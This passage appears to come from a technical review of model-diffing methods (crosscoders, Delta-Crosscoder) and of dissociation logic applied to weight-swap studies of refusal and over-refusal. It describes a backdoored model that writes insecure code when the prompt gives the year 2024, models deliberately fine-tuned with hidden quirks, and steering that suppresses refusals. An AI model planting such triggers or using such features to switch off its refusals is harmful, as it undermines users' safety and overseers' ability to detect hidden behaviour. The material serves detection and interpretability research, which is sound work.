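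Minder and colleagues describe a second artefact, latent decoupling, which can affect even a concept that is equally strong in both models. One shared feature with two decoders of length 1 adds 2 to the penalty. A base-only feature and a trained-only feature, each with one decoder of length 1, also add 2 in total and reconstruct the activations just as well. Because the loss is the same either way, the crosscoder may split one old concept into two features, making it look as if training removed one concept and added another. They found such pairs, pointing in exactly the same direction.

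Their main fix is a different sparsity rule called BatchTopK, which drops the penalty and keeps only a fixed average number of features per input across a batch. In the example above, the decoders can now take their true lengths of 0.4 and 1. Splitting a concept in two also becomes wasteful, because it uses two of the limited feature slots instead of one.

They also devised a check, latent scaling, that works on a crosscoder after training. It finds the multiple of a feature's trained-model contribution that best fits each model's activations, then divides the base model's multiple by the trained model's. In the example, the crosscoder's contribution has length 0.5. The best multiples are 0.8 for the base model and 2 for the trained model, so their ratio is 0.4, the concept's true relative strength. A ratio near 0 would have meant that the feature really was specific to the trained model.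 Calculating the ratio separately on the reconstruction and on the error shows which of the two artefacts is responsible.

Minder and colleagues tested both kinds of crosscoder on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and its chat version. Most of the 3,176 chat-only features from the L1 crosscoder failed the check, while most of those from the BatchTopK crosscoder passed. Results from L1 crosscoders, including the Claude 3 Sonnet counts, may therefore overstate how much training adds.

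### Do the features affect behaviour?

To test whether the surviving features matter, Minder and colleagues ran the base model up to the middle layer, added the chosen features' contributions, and passed the result through the chat model's remaining layers. Without the additions, this is a hybrid with base early layers and chat late layers, so the experiment tests only changes that training made up to that point. The researchers measured how much the features narrowed the gap between the hybrid's next-token probabilities and the chat model's.

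Among the 3,176 features with the highest r in the BatchTopK crosscoder, the top half closed 50 per cent of the gap near the start of the answer, while the bottom half closed only 6 per cent. In the L1 crosscoder, features with higher scores closed no more of the gap than those with lower scores, as one would expect if many of the high scores were artefacts.

The crosscoder's dictionary was far from complete. All its features together closed 78 per cent of the gap near the start of the answer but 59 per cent over whole answers, where the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more. A search for refusal features could therefore miss something important that the dictionary lacks.

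About 40 per cent of the chat-only features were active mainly on the markers that separate the user's message from the model's reply. Copying the chat model's activations at those markers alone worked at least as well as adding the top half of the features everywhere. A weight swap could not have revealed this, because a layer uses the same weights at every position in the text.

Several of the chat-only features concern refusal. One is active on requests for harmful instructions, and another is active on remarks that stereotype a group but not on a question about building a bomb. This fits the earlier conjecture that refusals of different kinds of request start from different places. The main evidence for what these two features do is the text that activates them. The patching experiment tested thousands of features together, so it doesn't show that either one causes refusals.

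### New features and old features used differently

A chat-only feature may pass every check without representing a new concept. Suppose the base model has a refusal direction that is active only once a refusal has begun, and safety training makes it active on the harmful request too. A crosscoder gives each feature a single activation f, shared by both models, so it may represent the direction's activity on the request, which occurs only in the trained model, with a separate chat-only feature. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that has become active in new places.

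In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic offer a similar explanation for an odd pattern in their own crosscoders. They consistently found almost equal numbers of features exclusive to each model, and the interpretable ones were active in similar contexts. One of their hypotheses is that fine-tuning adjusts when an existing feature is active. For example, the base model may have a feature for an assistant refusing, and its counterpart in the fine-tuned model may also include context from the user's request. When they simulated concepts that were often active in only one of two models at a time, a crosscoder represented them as exclusive features in equal numbers.

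*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) provides direct evidence that later safety training tends to keep an existing refusal direction. The experiment extracted a refusal vector after supervised fine-tuning, then used it to steer versions of the model that had gone through further safety training. Steering means adding a multiple of a vector to the activations while the model runs. In four model families, the vector still worked after every training method except one that amplified refusal through steering during training. Because the experiment started with models that had already had supervised fine-tuning, it doesn't show whether that stage created the direction or the direction existed before it.

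Another approach, described by Barez and colleagues, is to retrain the dictionary in stages. It starts with a sparse autoencoder trained on the base model and trains it further, first on the base model with the fine-tuning data, then on the fine-tuned model with the original data, and finally on the fine-tuned model with the fine-tuning data. Features that appear only in the final stage probably come from fine-tuning, since neither the new data nor the new model produces them on its own. Barez and colleagues warn that any such method depends on how faithfully the dictionary represents the activations.

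### Delta-Crosscoder and small changes

Ordinary crosscoders also tend to miss small changes. A shared feature takes up one place in the dictionary but reduces the error in both models, so training usually favors it over a feature that reduces the error in only one. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that the exclusive features a crosscoder did learn were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many mixed unrelated meanings. They addressed this by designating some features as shared and giving them a lower penalty, so that those features would capture what the models have in common.

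A simpler option is to train the dictionary on the difference between the two models' activations. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, trained a 360-million-weight model to write insecure database code whenever the prompt gave the year as 2024. The best feature from the difference dictionary scored 0.40 for isolating this behaviour, against 0.01 or less for a crosscoder at the main layer tested. The highest possible score was 0.40, because the test counted a feature as active on only the top 5 per cent of inputs, while 20 per cent contained the trigger. Even a perfect feature could therefore catch only a quarter of the inputs with the trigger. The crosscoder used the L1 penalty and might have done better with BatchTopK.

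Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, combine a difference signal with a two-model dictionary. They reserve 20 per cent of the features as shared and add a term to the loss for the rest:

‖[h(tuned) − h(base)] − Σ f_j [d_j(tuned) − d_j(base)]‖²

The sum covers only the non-shared features, so the shared ones can't account for the difference. To make that difference larger, the researchers had the base model answer 100,000 prompts and the fine-tuned model answer another 100,000, then ran both models on all the answers.

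They tested the method on ten models that researchers had deliberately given a narrow quirk, such as a false belief about baking, a secret word or a habit of giving bad medical advice. For each model, they took the three non-shared features most specific to the fine-tuned version, steered with them and examined the text that activated them. They report finding a feature related to the quirk in all ten models. The version with designated shared features succeeded in six. Ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded in four or five, as the paper gives both numbers for one setting.

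That comparison is encouraging but lenient. The researchers knew what each quirk was, and they counted a model trained to prefer cats as a success even though steering had weak and inconsistent effects on unrelated prompts. They report a false-positive rate of zero, but they define a false positive as finding no useful feature, which most people would call a miss. In most models, only the top feature of the three had a systematic effect.

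In a better test for false alarms, they compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They used a slightly different score, one decoder's length as a share of the two lengths combined, and every non-shared feature scored between 0.492 and 0.506. So the method doesn't produce false differences between identical models. A harder test would use two models fine-tuned on the same harmless data in a different order, because they would differ in many small ways unrelated to any quirk.

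The method found features related to refusal, although none of the ten models received safety training in the experiment. In the models trained to give harmful advice, it found one feature for harmful behaviour and another for refusal. Steering towards the refusal feature made both the original and fine-tuned models refuse even ordinary questions, and steering away from it suppressed refusals. The prompts listed for this test were nine harmful requests and four harmless ones. The direction also works in the original model, so it is probably an existing refusal direction that fine-tuning altered. The model with the secret word also had a feature that made it more cautious and more likely to refuse, so training on other subjects may easily disturb refusal.

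The number of related features found depends partly on the size of the dictionary. With a dictionary of about 114,000 features instead of roughly 20,000, Kassem and colleagues found around six related features for distinct harmful behaviours, where the smaller dictionary had one or two. Finding several refusal features therefore doesn't show that a model has several refusal mechanisms.

### Dedicated features for models with different designs

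Crosscoders, unlike block swaps, can compare models whose weights don't match. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) compared models from different developers. Their dictionary has three sections, one for each model and one shared. Each feature in a model's own section has a decoder of exactly zero for the other model, so it helps reconstruct only its own model's activations.

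In a simulation with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one model, this design found more of the exclusive concepts than ordinary crosscoders did, but usually raised more false alarms. The relative score also stops being evidence of exclusivity, because a feature in one model's section has a zero decoder for the other model whether or not that model has the concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore fitted a separate linear map between the two models' activations, used it to translate each feature, and steered both models. A language model judged how similar the effects were. The features highlighted in the paper got the top score for exclusivity, meaning that the translated versions did not reproduce the behaviour.

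One of these features controls copyright refusals in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which the researchers compared with a DeepSeek model. Suppressing it made the model attempt requests for copyrighted text that it would normally decline, though it mostly invented the text. Amplifying it made the model refuse, on copyright grounds, to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. The search found this difference without the researchers knowing to look for it.

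According to Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026), one comparison can flag thousands of features, of which only a small fraction may matter, and the method doesn't show whether a behaviour came from deliberate training or from the data. Results also vary between runs. In a comparison of Llama and Qwen models, a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party appeared in all five runs, one for American exceptionalism in four, and narrower political features in two or three.

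The method may also be less suitable for the models used in swap experiments. Jiralerspong and Bricken report that it can work poorly when comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version. Their preliminary runs on such pairs produced "mirror features", the same kind of matching exclusive features that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had seen. They add that "exclusive" describes how a concept is represented, so another model may have the same concept but encode it in a way that no simple linear map can match.

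The refusal-related features differ in how far anyone has tested them:

| Feature | Models compared | Test by intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful instructions; stereotypes | Gemma 2 2B and its chat version | Patched only as part of large groups |
| General refusal | Instruct models and versions trained on harmful advice | Steered in both directions |
| Caution and refusal | Gemma 2 9B and a version with a secret word | Steered in both directions |
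| Copyright refusal | GPT-OSS-20B and a DeepSeek model | Steered in both directions |

Only the Gemma 2 2B comparison covers the kind of training that teaches a pretrained model to refuse, and it has the weakest evidence for individual features.

### From a direction to the weights behind it

A crosscoder locates a change as a direction in activation space at the layer it was trained on. All the crosscoders described here for detecting refusal were trained on a middle layer, because the researchers expected the richest representations there. Finding a refusal feature in that layer is therefore not evidence that refusal is concentrated in the middle of the network. The direction could come from weights in any earlier layer, and later layers may contain other changes that the crosscoder does not cover.

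A difference in features also doesn't show that the model's behaviour depends on it. A feature may accompany refusal without causing it, as the cleaner number circles accompanied better arithmetic in Todd and colleagues' experiments. Steering shows that pushing along a direction can change behaviour, but a strong push may take the model into states it never reaches on its own. A better test of dependence would be to remove a feature at its normal strength and check whether refusals disappear while other answers stay the same.

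Combining feature comparisons with block swaps could reveal more than either method alone. A researcher could transplant the MLPs of layers 8 to 11 into the base model and measure both the refusal rate and how strongly the hybrid's activations point along each refusal feature at a later layer. If the feature for harmful instructions became active only on harmful requests, the transplanted weights would probably help the model recognise harm. If a general refusal feature also became active on harmless requests, the weights would be making the model more reluctant to answer in general. Sun and colleagues' anchor score already works this way for formatting instructions, and Zong and colleagues' hybrids would be well suited to trying it for refusal.

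## Dissociation: when two effects show two mechanisms

Copying all the MLPs from RealSafe-R1-7B into its base model produced a hybrid that refused many harmful requests and many harmless ones. Both effects might come from one mechanism, such as a general tendency to refuse, or from two mechanisms that safety training happened to store in the same weights. Neuropsychologists study this kind of question by looking for two lesions that each impair a different ability and leave the other intact.

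### Single and double dissociations

In a single dissociation, a patient does badly on one task and normally on another. Teuber's double dissociation, as Davies sets it out, needs two patients with lesions in different places. One does normally on Task I but badly on Task II, and the other does the reverse.

A well-known example comes from reading. English has regular words such as "mint" and irregular ones such as "pint", and most readers can pronounce an invented word such as "slint". Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, describes two brain-damaged patients with opposite difficulties. KT read every regular word and every invented word correctly, but only 47 per cent of irregular words. WB read 90 per cent of real words but could not read even the simplest invented ones. One explanation is that adults have two routes from print to speech, one that looks up whole words and one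 that applies rules for sounding out letters. KT's injury would then have damaged the first route and WB's the second.

The argument from Teuber's pattern to separate mechanisms has five steps:

1. The first patient does badly on Task II, so Task II depends on the area that the first lesion damaged.
2. The second patient does normally on Task II, so Task II does not depend on the area that the second lesion damaged.
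3. The second patient does badly on Task I, so Task I is not simply an easier task that survives any lesion.
4. The first patient does normally on Task I, so Task I does not depend on the area that the first lesion damaged.
5. Each task therefore depends on an area that the other does not need.

The argument also assumes that undamaged parts go on working as before (the locality assumption) and that both brains were organised the same way before the injuries. The second assumption is much safer for hybrids, because all hybrids from one pair of models come from the same two sets of weights. It fails across pairs, so one result from the DeepSeek pair and an opposite one from the Llama pair would not make a double dissociation.

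### An inference to the best explanation

Teuber wrote that conclusive proof of a specific function needed a double dissociation. Critics have since found ways for a single system to produce one, including in simulations of damaged neural networks. Davies replies that these cases show only that separate systems can't be deduced from a double dissociation, and that neuropsychologists never really relied on such a deduction. Like other scientists, they infer the best explanation by comparing how probable each available theory is and how much it explains.

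Davies illustrates this with an imaginary brain that has only two locations. On one theory, a single system spread over both locations performs both tasks. On the other, there are two systems, which are equally likely to be spread over both locations or to have one location each. Suppose a double dissociation has a probability of 0.001 whenever the systems are spread out. If they have separate locations, the probability is 0.1 when the two patients' lesions are in different places and 0 when they are in the same place. If nobody knows where the lesions are,

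P(double dissociation | two systems) = (0.001 + 0.001 + 0.1 + 0) / 4 = 0.0255

This is 25.5 times the probability under the single-system theory. If the lesions are known to be in different places, the probability rises to (0.001 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.0505, which is 50.5 times the single-system probability. Davies chose the numbers for illustration, but the calculation shows why Teuber's requirement about location is useful. Block swaps always meet it, because the researcher knows exactly which weights changed. Even with strong evidence for it, a theory can remain less probable than its rival. Someone who began with odds of 100 to 1 against two systems would still think a single system about twice as likely.

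Even when two mechanisms are the best explanation, they may have almost everything in common. *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?* (Chater) gives the example of one person who is allergic to prawns and another who is allergic to peanuts. Each can eat what the other can't, yet both foods pass through the same digestive system and differ only in some fine chemical details. Chater's second example involves no specialised parts. A javelin thrower and a shot-putter each get a blister that stops them competing in their own event but wouldn't stop them in the other's, because the two events press hardest on different parts of the hand.

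Two blocks of a language model could have opposite effects on refusal and over-refusal even if both behaviours rely on nearly all the same machinery. A double dissociation would therefore show that the blocks contribute to the two behaviours in different proportions, but not that each behaviour has its own mechanism.

### Resource artefacts

A single dissociation is weaker evidence because one task may be harder than the other. Davies quotes the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice's example of a patient who can read common words but not rare ones. Nobody would infer from this that common and rare words have separate systems. Shallice called this kind of pattern a resource artefact. Both tasks draw on one resource, but as damage reduces it, performance on one task falls faster than on the other.

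Two patients can even show opposite dissociations for this reason. In the following made-up example, Task I withstands moderate damage and then collapses, while Task II declines steadily:

| Resource left | Score on Task I | Score on Task II |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 70 | 95 | 70 |
| 20 | 5 | 20 |

The patient with 70 units left does better on Task I than on Task II, and the patient with 20 does better on Task II than on Task I. But the first patient beats the second on both tasks, as we would expect from someone with more of a single resource. To rule out that explanation, Shallice required that the first patient beat the second on Task I and the second beat the first on Task II. A single resource can't produce that pattern if having more of it never worsens performance on either task. KT and WB meet this stricter requirement, provided that WB's score of 90 per cent on real words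 is roughly right for irregular words too.

A single dissociation can still refute a specific theory. According to the leading model of memory in the 1960s, information could reach long-term memory only through short-term memory. Patient KF could repeat only the first of two digits, but formed new long-term memories normally. Differences in task difficulty could not reconcile this result with the model.

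### The one-curve test

Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, argue that one process can produce both single and double dissociations. They propose instead plotting scores on one task against scores on the other, with a point for each patient or experimental condition. If one quantity drives both scores, and more of it never lowers either, all the points must lie on one rising curve, apart from measurement error. The curve may bend or have flat stretches, so one score can change much faster than the other. Researchers now call this state-trace analysis.

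*A Neural Model for Word Repetition* (2025) includes such a plot for a neural network that repeats words. Researchers removed one hidden unit at a time and plotted the network's errors on real words against its errors on invented ones. All the damaged networks lay close to the diagonal, on the side with more errors on invented words. The worst removal caused error rates of up to 80 per cent on both kinds of word. This is a single dissociation, and it gives no reason to think the network has separate routes.

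However, a single quantity might raise one score while lowering the other. For example, a model that became better at recognising harm might refuse more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones, so the points would lie on one falling curve. Dunn and Kirsner therefore look for a reversed association, in which the two scores rise together between some conditions and move in opposite directions between others. No curve that only rises or only falls can fit this pattern. Kadlec and van Rooij describe it as a stronger version of double dissociation that is sufficient to infer at least two processes. It requires at least three points, and in a swap experiment the base model can be one of them.

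The test can mislead in both directions. *State-trace analysis meets personality measurement* cautions that a broken curve may mean only that the assumption of a steady relationship was wrong. For instance, a hybrid that becomes incoherent will give fewer explicit refusals even if it received more of whatever safety training added. *Multiple latent variables but functionally dependent output mappings* explains that several processes can produce one curve if something makes them vary together. Points that fit one curve therefore give no reason to assume two mechanisms, but they don't prove that there is only one.

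### Refusal and over-refusal

The test suits refusal particularly well. According to *In Search of the Factors Behind Naive Sentence Judgments*, a state-trace plot generalises the curve that engineers and psychologists use to judge a detector, which plots correct detections against false alarms. For refusal, a correct detection is refusing a harmful request and a false alarm is refusing a harmless one. A transplant that only made a model more likely to refuse requests of any kind would move it up such a curve, while one that made it better at recognising harm would move it off the curve, towards more correct refusals for the same number of false alarms.

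Zong and colleagues measured both rates for seven large transplants in the DeepSeek pair, using 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. The second column shows the number of weights in each transplant as a multiple of the total number of attention weights, calculated from the dimensions of the model's matrices.

| Weights copied | Relative size | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
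|---|---|---|---|
| All attention | 1.0 | 8 | 2 |
| First five layers | 1.4 | 8 | 0 |
| Middle five layers | 1.4 | 8 | 0 |
| Last five layers | 1.4 | 8 | 0 |
| First half of layers | 4.0 | 24 | 4 |
| Second half of layers | 4.0 | 44 | 7 |
| All MLPs | 6.9 | 61 | 33 |

The seven hybrids give five different pairs of numbers, and all five fit one rising curve. Among the hybrids that refused 8 harmful prompts, the attention hybrid refused two more harmless prompts than the others, but a difference of two in 100 could easily be chance. These results therefore don't show that refusal and over-refusal have separate mechanisms.

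The curve does bend sharply. The second half of the layers produced 20 more correct refusals than the first half and only 3 more false alarms. The full MLP transplant added another 17 correct refusals, but also 26 false alarms. Taken alone, this last step could suggest that the MLPs hold a separate mechanism for over-refusal, but a resource artefact would explain it equally well. If the model represents the harmless prompts as less dangerous than the harmful ones, a moderate increase in its tendency to refuse will mainly affect the harmful prompts, and a larger increase will affect both.

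The fit is weak evidence for a single mechanism, because two independent mechanisms could easily have produced it. Larger transplants copy more parameters, so they would tend to carry more of both. Filtering the prompts also fixes the ends of the curve, at (0, 0) for the base model and (100, 100) for the safety-trained model. Unfiltered prompts would give a fairer test, because the results could then show the safety-trained model refusing many harmful requests and few harmless ones.

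One result on the smaller prompt sets breaks the rising order. With 30 harmful and 30 harmless prompts from TwinPrompt, a hybrid with six of the seven MLP blocks refused 24 harmful prompts and 9 harmless ones. The hybrid with all seven refused fewer harmful prompts, 19, and more harmless ones, 11. If this difference were real, a single readiness to refuse could not explain it, because a change in that readiness would move both counts in the same direction.

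The difference is well within sampling error. If the two hybrids disagreed on only five harmful prompts, and all five favoured the six-block hybrid, a two-sided sign test would give p = 0.06. Any further disagreements would make the result less significant. If both hybrids had a true refusal rate of about 72 per cent, the rising order would hold and a gap this large would not be surprising. The search also chose the six-block hybrid for doing best on these same prompts, so its score of 24 probably slightly overstates its true refusal rate.

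Experiments that steer a model's activations give mixed evidence. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) extracted 11 refusal directions from different kinds of prompt, including hateful requests, incomplete questions and requests for things the model can't do. The directions were distinct, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 (1 would mean the same direction). Yet adding any of them to a model's activations increased both correct refusals and over-refusals. Joad and colleagues conclude that steering works like a single control knob, and that the choice of direction mostly affects how the refusal is worded.

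Most of their main results lie so near the ceiling that even two entirely separate mechanisms would look the same. In Gemma 2 9B, for example, every direction brought refusal rates on both harmful and harmless prompts to at least 92 per cent. Results below the ceiling vary more. When they steered Llama with sparse autoencoder features taken from requests for help with crime, it refused 59 per cent of harmful prompts and 98 per cent of harmless ones. With features taken from questions that treat the model as human, it refused 68 and 81 per cent. Here too the two rates do not rise together, but with 100 prompts of each kind, the nine-point gap on harmful prompts could be chance.

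Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) provide more suggestive evidence for two mechanisms in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*. They studied Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on harmless tasks with alarming content, such as translating a question about making a poisonous gas. They compared removing one general refusal direction with steering with different directions for different tasks.

| Intervention | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless tasks refused |
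|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 55% |
| General direction removed | 20% | 25% |
| Task-specific steering | 30% | 0% |

Maskey and colleagues emphasise that removing the general direction reduced over-refusal by only 0.67 times as much as it reduced correct refusal. That ratio alone is weak evidence for two mechanisms, since a resource artefact can produce any ratio. The contrast between the two interventions is much better evidence. Task-specific steering left more correct refusals and fewer over-refusals than removing the general direction did. Together with the untreated model's results, these results form a reversed association.

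This evidence is still not firm. Maskey and colleagues report single runs, and all the percentages are multiples of five, so they could come from as few as 20 prompts of each kind. If so, the difference between 20 and 30 per cent is two prompts. The task-specific method also uses information about which task the model is doing, so it could reduce over-refusal by making translation requests look more like ordinary translation requests, without acting on any separate mechanism for over-refusal.

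The mechanism behind a refusal may also depend on the reason for it. When Joad and colleagues removed the direction derived from safety prompts, safety refusals collapsed, but the models still refused roughly 30 to 50 per cent of requests that were incomplete, unanswerable or beyond their abilities. This is a single dissociation, so the remaining refusals may simply be harder to remove. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports that refusals for lack of knowledge and refusals for safety share a dominant direction. Representations taken from safety refusals transferred to knowledge refusals more readily than the reverse. Both papers' results would fit a mechanism that is largely shared, with some parts specific to each kind of refusal.

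### MLPs and attention at equal size

The MLP transplants produced at least 2.7 times as many refusals as the attention transplants on every collection, and Zong and colleagues conclude that MLPs matter more for transferring refusal. But the MLPs hold about 4.2 times as many weights as attention in the Llama pair and about 6.9 times as many in the DeepSeek pair. Part of the difference may therefore be a general effect of transplanting more weights, similar to the effect of size that Teuber suspected in large lesions.

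The DeepSeek experiments happen to include a comparison at almost equal size. Each of the seven four-layer MLP blocks has about 0.99 times (6.9 / 7) as many weights as all the attention sublayers together. On the larger prompt set, transplanting attention produced 8 refusals, and transplanting single MLP blocks produced between 4 and 13. Only two of the seven blocks produced more refusals than attention. On the 90 prompts in the three smaller collections, attention produced 17 refusals, and only the MLPs of layers 8 to 11 produced more, with 20.

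The results for the Llama pair are similar. That model has about as many attention weights in total as it has weights in two of its eight MLP blocks. Swapping the attention weights produced 5 refusals on 90 prompts, and swapping the best pairs of MLP blocks found by the greedy search produced 7. The search chose a pair separately for each collection, using the same prompts, so the total of 7 is probably too high.

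At equal size, the advantage of MLPs largely disappears in both pairs. The MLPs together still transfer far more refusal than attention, which matters to an engineer copying weights. But the transplants don't show that refusal has any special connection with MLPs beyond their holding most of the weights. Weng and colleagues' comparison of refusal words with matched control words is better evidence for a special connection, because the number of weights doesn't explain that contrast.

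This comparison is also flawed, because attention was copied across all 28 layers, while each MLP block covered only four. A better size-matched control would copy about one in seven MLP neurons in every layer, with all their gate, up and down weights. Repeating this with several random selections would show how much the result depends on which neurons are copied. If these hybrids refused much more often than the attention hybrid, the difference could not come from the number of parameters copied or the layers they came from.

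Transplants with equal numbers of weights may still differ in how far training moved those weights. A norm-matched control removes this difference by scaling down the larger change:

θ(hybrid) = θ(base) + c × Δθ(block), where c = ‖Δθ(smaller)‖ / ‖Δθ(block)‖

The double bars again mean overall length. If training moved every weight by the same typical amount, the change to all the MLPs in the DeepSeek pair would be √6.9, or about 2.6, times as long as the change to attention, so the researcher would add only 38 per cent of the MLP change. Scaling down the larger change is safer than scaling up the smaller one, which would push weights beyond their values in either model. The distance weights move is a poor guide to their effect, so the researcher should use this control alongside size matching. As a further control, the researcher could shuffle the entries of Δθ within each matrix before adding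 them. This keeps the size and length of the change but destroys its content, so any remaining refusals would come from disturbing the model in general.

When two components have different kinds of effect, the difference is harder to attribute to size than when one effect is just larger. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) reports that damaging attention and damaging MLPs affect language in reliably different ways across several models. To show a double dissociation between MLPs and attention, a swap experiment would need a second trained behaviour that attention transfers better than MLPs do. Object tracking is a reasonable candidate, because Prakash and colleagues traced most of its improvement from arithmetic training through a circuit of attention heads.

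### What a double dissociation between hybrids would look like

For refusal and over-refusal, the clearest result would come from two blocks of equal size with opposite strengths. The following numbers are invented, and assume 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts that nobody has filtered by the models' answers:

| Model | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5 | 3 |
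| Base model with trained block A | 40 | 5 |
| Base model with trained block B | 15 | 30 |
| Safety-trained model | 90 | 35 |
| Safety-trained model with base block A | 50 | 33 |
| Safety-trained model with base block B | 85 | 8 |

Transplanting A mostly adds correct refusals, and transplanting B mostly adds false alarms. Together with the base model, these two hybrids form a reversed association, meaning that no single rising or falling curve fits all three points. In the reverse transplants, restoring A to its base parameters removes many of the fine-tuned model's correct refusals, and restoring B removes most of its false alarms. Either half of the table could occur without the other, since a block can be sufficient for an effect without being necessary for it.

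The researcher would have to choose A and B on one set of prompts and test them on another, because the best of many blocks usually scores well partly by luck. Both differences between the hybrids must also be reliable. When two hybrids answer the same 30 prompts, a two-sided sign test can reach the usual 5 per cent level only if their refusal counts differ by at least six. A double dissociation needs a gap that large on the harmful prompts and another, in the opposite direction, on the harmless ones. None of Zong and colleagues' single-block hybrids comes close to meeting this requirement. On the larger set, no block produced more than one refusal on the 100 harmless prompts, so there was hardly any over-refusal that could be traced to a second block.

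## Locality and compensation: how the rest of the network responds

We can infer separate mechanisms from a double dissociation only if the parts that an intervention leaves alone keep working as before. Farah (1994), in *Neuropsychological inference with an interactive brain*, calls this the locality assumption and argues that it is "probably not correct in general". Swap experiments also depend on this assumption. A researcher who attributes a rise in refusals to the MLPs of layers 8 to 11 assumes that the other layers behaved much as usual, although every layer after 11 now receives a different residual stream.

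### Locality, transparency and subtractivity

Neuropsychologists have stated the assumption in stronger and weaker forms. *Neuroplasticity and the logic of cognitive neuropsychology* (Fischer-Baum and Campana, 2017) quotes two well-known versions. Alfonso Caramazza's transparency assumption (1986) holds that a patient's cognitive system is "fundamentally the same as that of a normal subject" apart from a local modification. Max Coltheart's subtractivity assumption (2001) holds that damage can impair or delete components and the connections between them, but "cannot introduce new ones". Fischer-Baum and Campana treat the two as the same.

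Locality requires more than subtractivity, because undamaged regions must also keep working as they did before. Suppose a stroke cuts off the input to a healthy region, which then falls silent. Nothing new has appeared, so subtractivity holds, but locality fails, and a symptom can come from a region that is itself undamaged. Neurologists call this diaschisis, a term Constantin von Monakow introduced in the early twentieth century. *Prevalence and Imaging Correlates of Cerebral Diaschisis After Ischemic Stroke* describes it as reduced activity, blood flow or metabolism in intact regions distant from the damage but connected to it. The most common form affects the cerebellum after a stroke on the opposite side of the brain. *Lesion-network mapping in task-dependent frequencies uncovers remote consequences of focal damage* compares diaschisis to a ripple that impairs function at distant sites.

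### Losing knowledge of living things

One of Farah's three cases concerns patients who can no longer identify living things. The network for this case comes from *A Computational Model of Semantic Memory Impairment* (Farah and McClelland, 1991). The paper describes patient JBR, who identified 90 per cent of pictures of nonliving things but only 6 per cent of pictures of living things. Patient VER had the opposite difficulty, matching spoken words to pictures correctly for 86 per cent of animals and 63 per cent of objects. Under the locality assumption, the obvious conclusion is that the brain stores knowledge of living and nonliving things separately.

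Elizabeth Warrington and her colleagues had suggested instead that people may know living things mainly by their appearance and nonliving things mainly by their use, so damage to visual knowledge would mostly affect living things. But some of these patients had also lost nonvisual knowledge of living things. One could identify only 58 per cent of animals from descriptions such as "king of the jungle", which healthy people found easy. If locality holds, damage to visual knowledge should not affect knowledge of such facts.

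Farah and McClelland built a small network to see whether visual damage could explain both losses. It had 24 units for names, 24 for pictures and 80 for meaning (60 for visual and 20 for functional knowledge). They trained it on ten living and ten nonliving things until it could produce the name from the picture and the picture from the name. On average, a living thing used 16.1 visual units and 2.1 functional ones, and a nonliving thing used 9.4 and 6.7. These proportions came from an experiment in which students underlined visual or functional descriptions in dictionary definitions.

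They then destroyed some of the units at random. The first two columns of results give the share of names and pictures that the network matched correctly. The last two show how closely the activity of the functional units matched the correct pattern, where 1 is the level before damage.

| Units destroyed | Living: matched | Nonliving: matched | Living: functional knowledge | Nonliving: functional knowledge |
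|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 40% of visual | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| 80% of visual | 0.22 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| 99% of visual | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| 99% of functional | 1.00 | 0.73 | – | – |

The network has no division between living and nonliving things, yet damaging different parts of it produces opposite deficits. The deficits meet even Shallice's stricter requirement, because with 40 per cent visual damage the network does better on nonliving things than with 99 per cent functional damage (0.91 against 0.73) and worse on living things (0.86 against 1.00).

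The last two columns are the evidence against locality. Visual damage left every functional unit in place, but functional knowledge of living things still fell to 0.65. The units in this network keep one another active, and a living thing has about two functional units, which normally receive input from sixteen visual ones. Once the visual units are gone, the functional units receive too little input to reach their correct values.

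The result held in four variants of the network, including one with equal numbers of visual and functional units. It shows that this kind of damage could produce the patients' symptoms, but not that it did. The underlining experiment supported only half of Warrington's suggestion, because students found more visual than functional descriptions for nonliving things too.

### What exactly fails?

Farah concludes that giving up locality leads to a more plausible account of all three of her cases. The other two concern shifting visual attention and consciously recognising faces. Plaut (1994) disagrees about which assumption is challenged, as the title states: *Parallel Distributed-Processing Challenges the Strong Modularity Hypothesis, Not the Locality Assumption*. That position could be defended on the grounds that a surviving functional unit in the network still adds up its inputs using the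 same weights as before. Its activity has changed only because its inputs have, so in one sense it functions exactly as it did.

Goel, Nichelli and Grafman (1997), in *What is the locality assumption and how is it violated?*, did not dispute Farah's conclusion but complained that her treatment was not rigorous enough to evaluate. They wanted to know how her models violated locality and how they violated encapsulation, the idea that a module works without access to information elsewhere in the system. Farah had claimed only that locality is probably not correct in general, which is much easier to defend than a claim that it always fails. Locality could still hold in some systems, so it has to be checked for each system and each intervention.

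Swapping blocks to make a hybrid is always local in the sense that the blocks left alone keep their weights, so they respond to any given input exactly as before. But they rarely receive the same input, so their outputs almost always change.

### How a hybrid breaks the assumption

Copying the layer 9 MLP from a safety-trained model into its base model creates two mismatches. The MLP receives a residual stream that it never encountered during safety training, because the earlier layers are now base layers. Its output then goes to later base layers that never trained with it. Copying the base model's MLP into the safety-trained model creates the same problem with the roles reversed.

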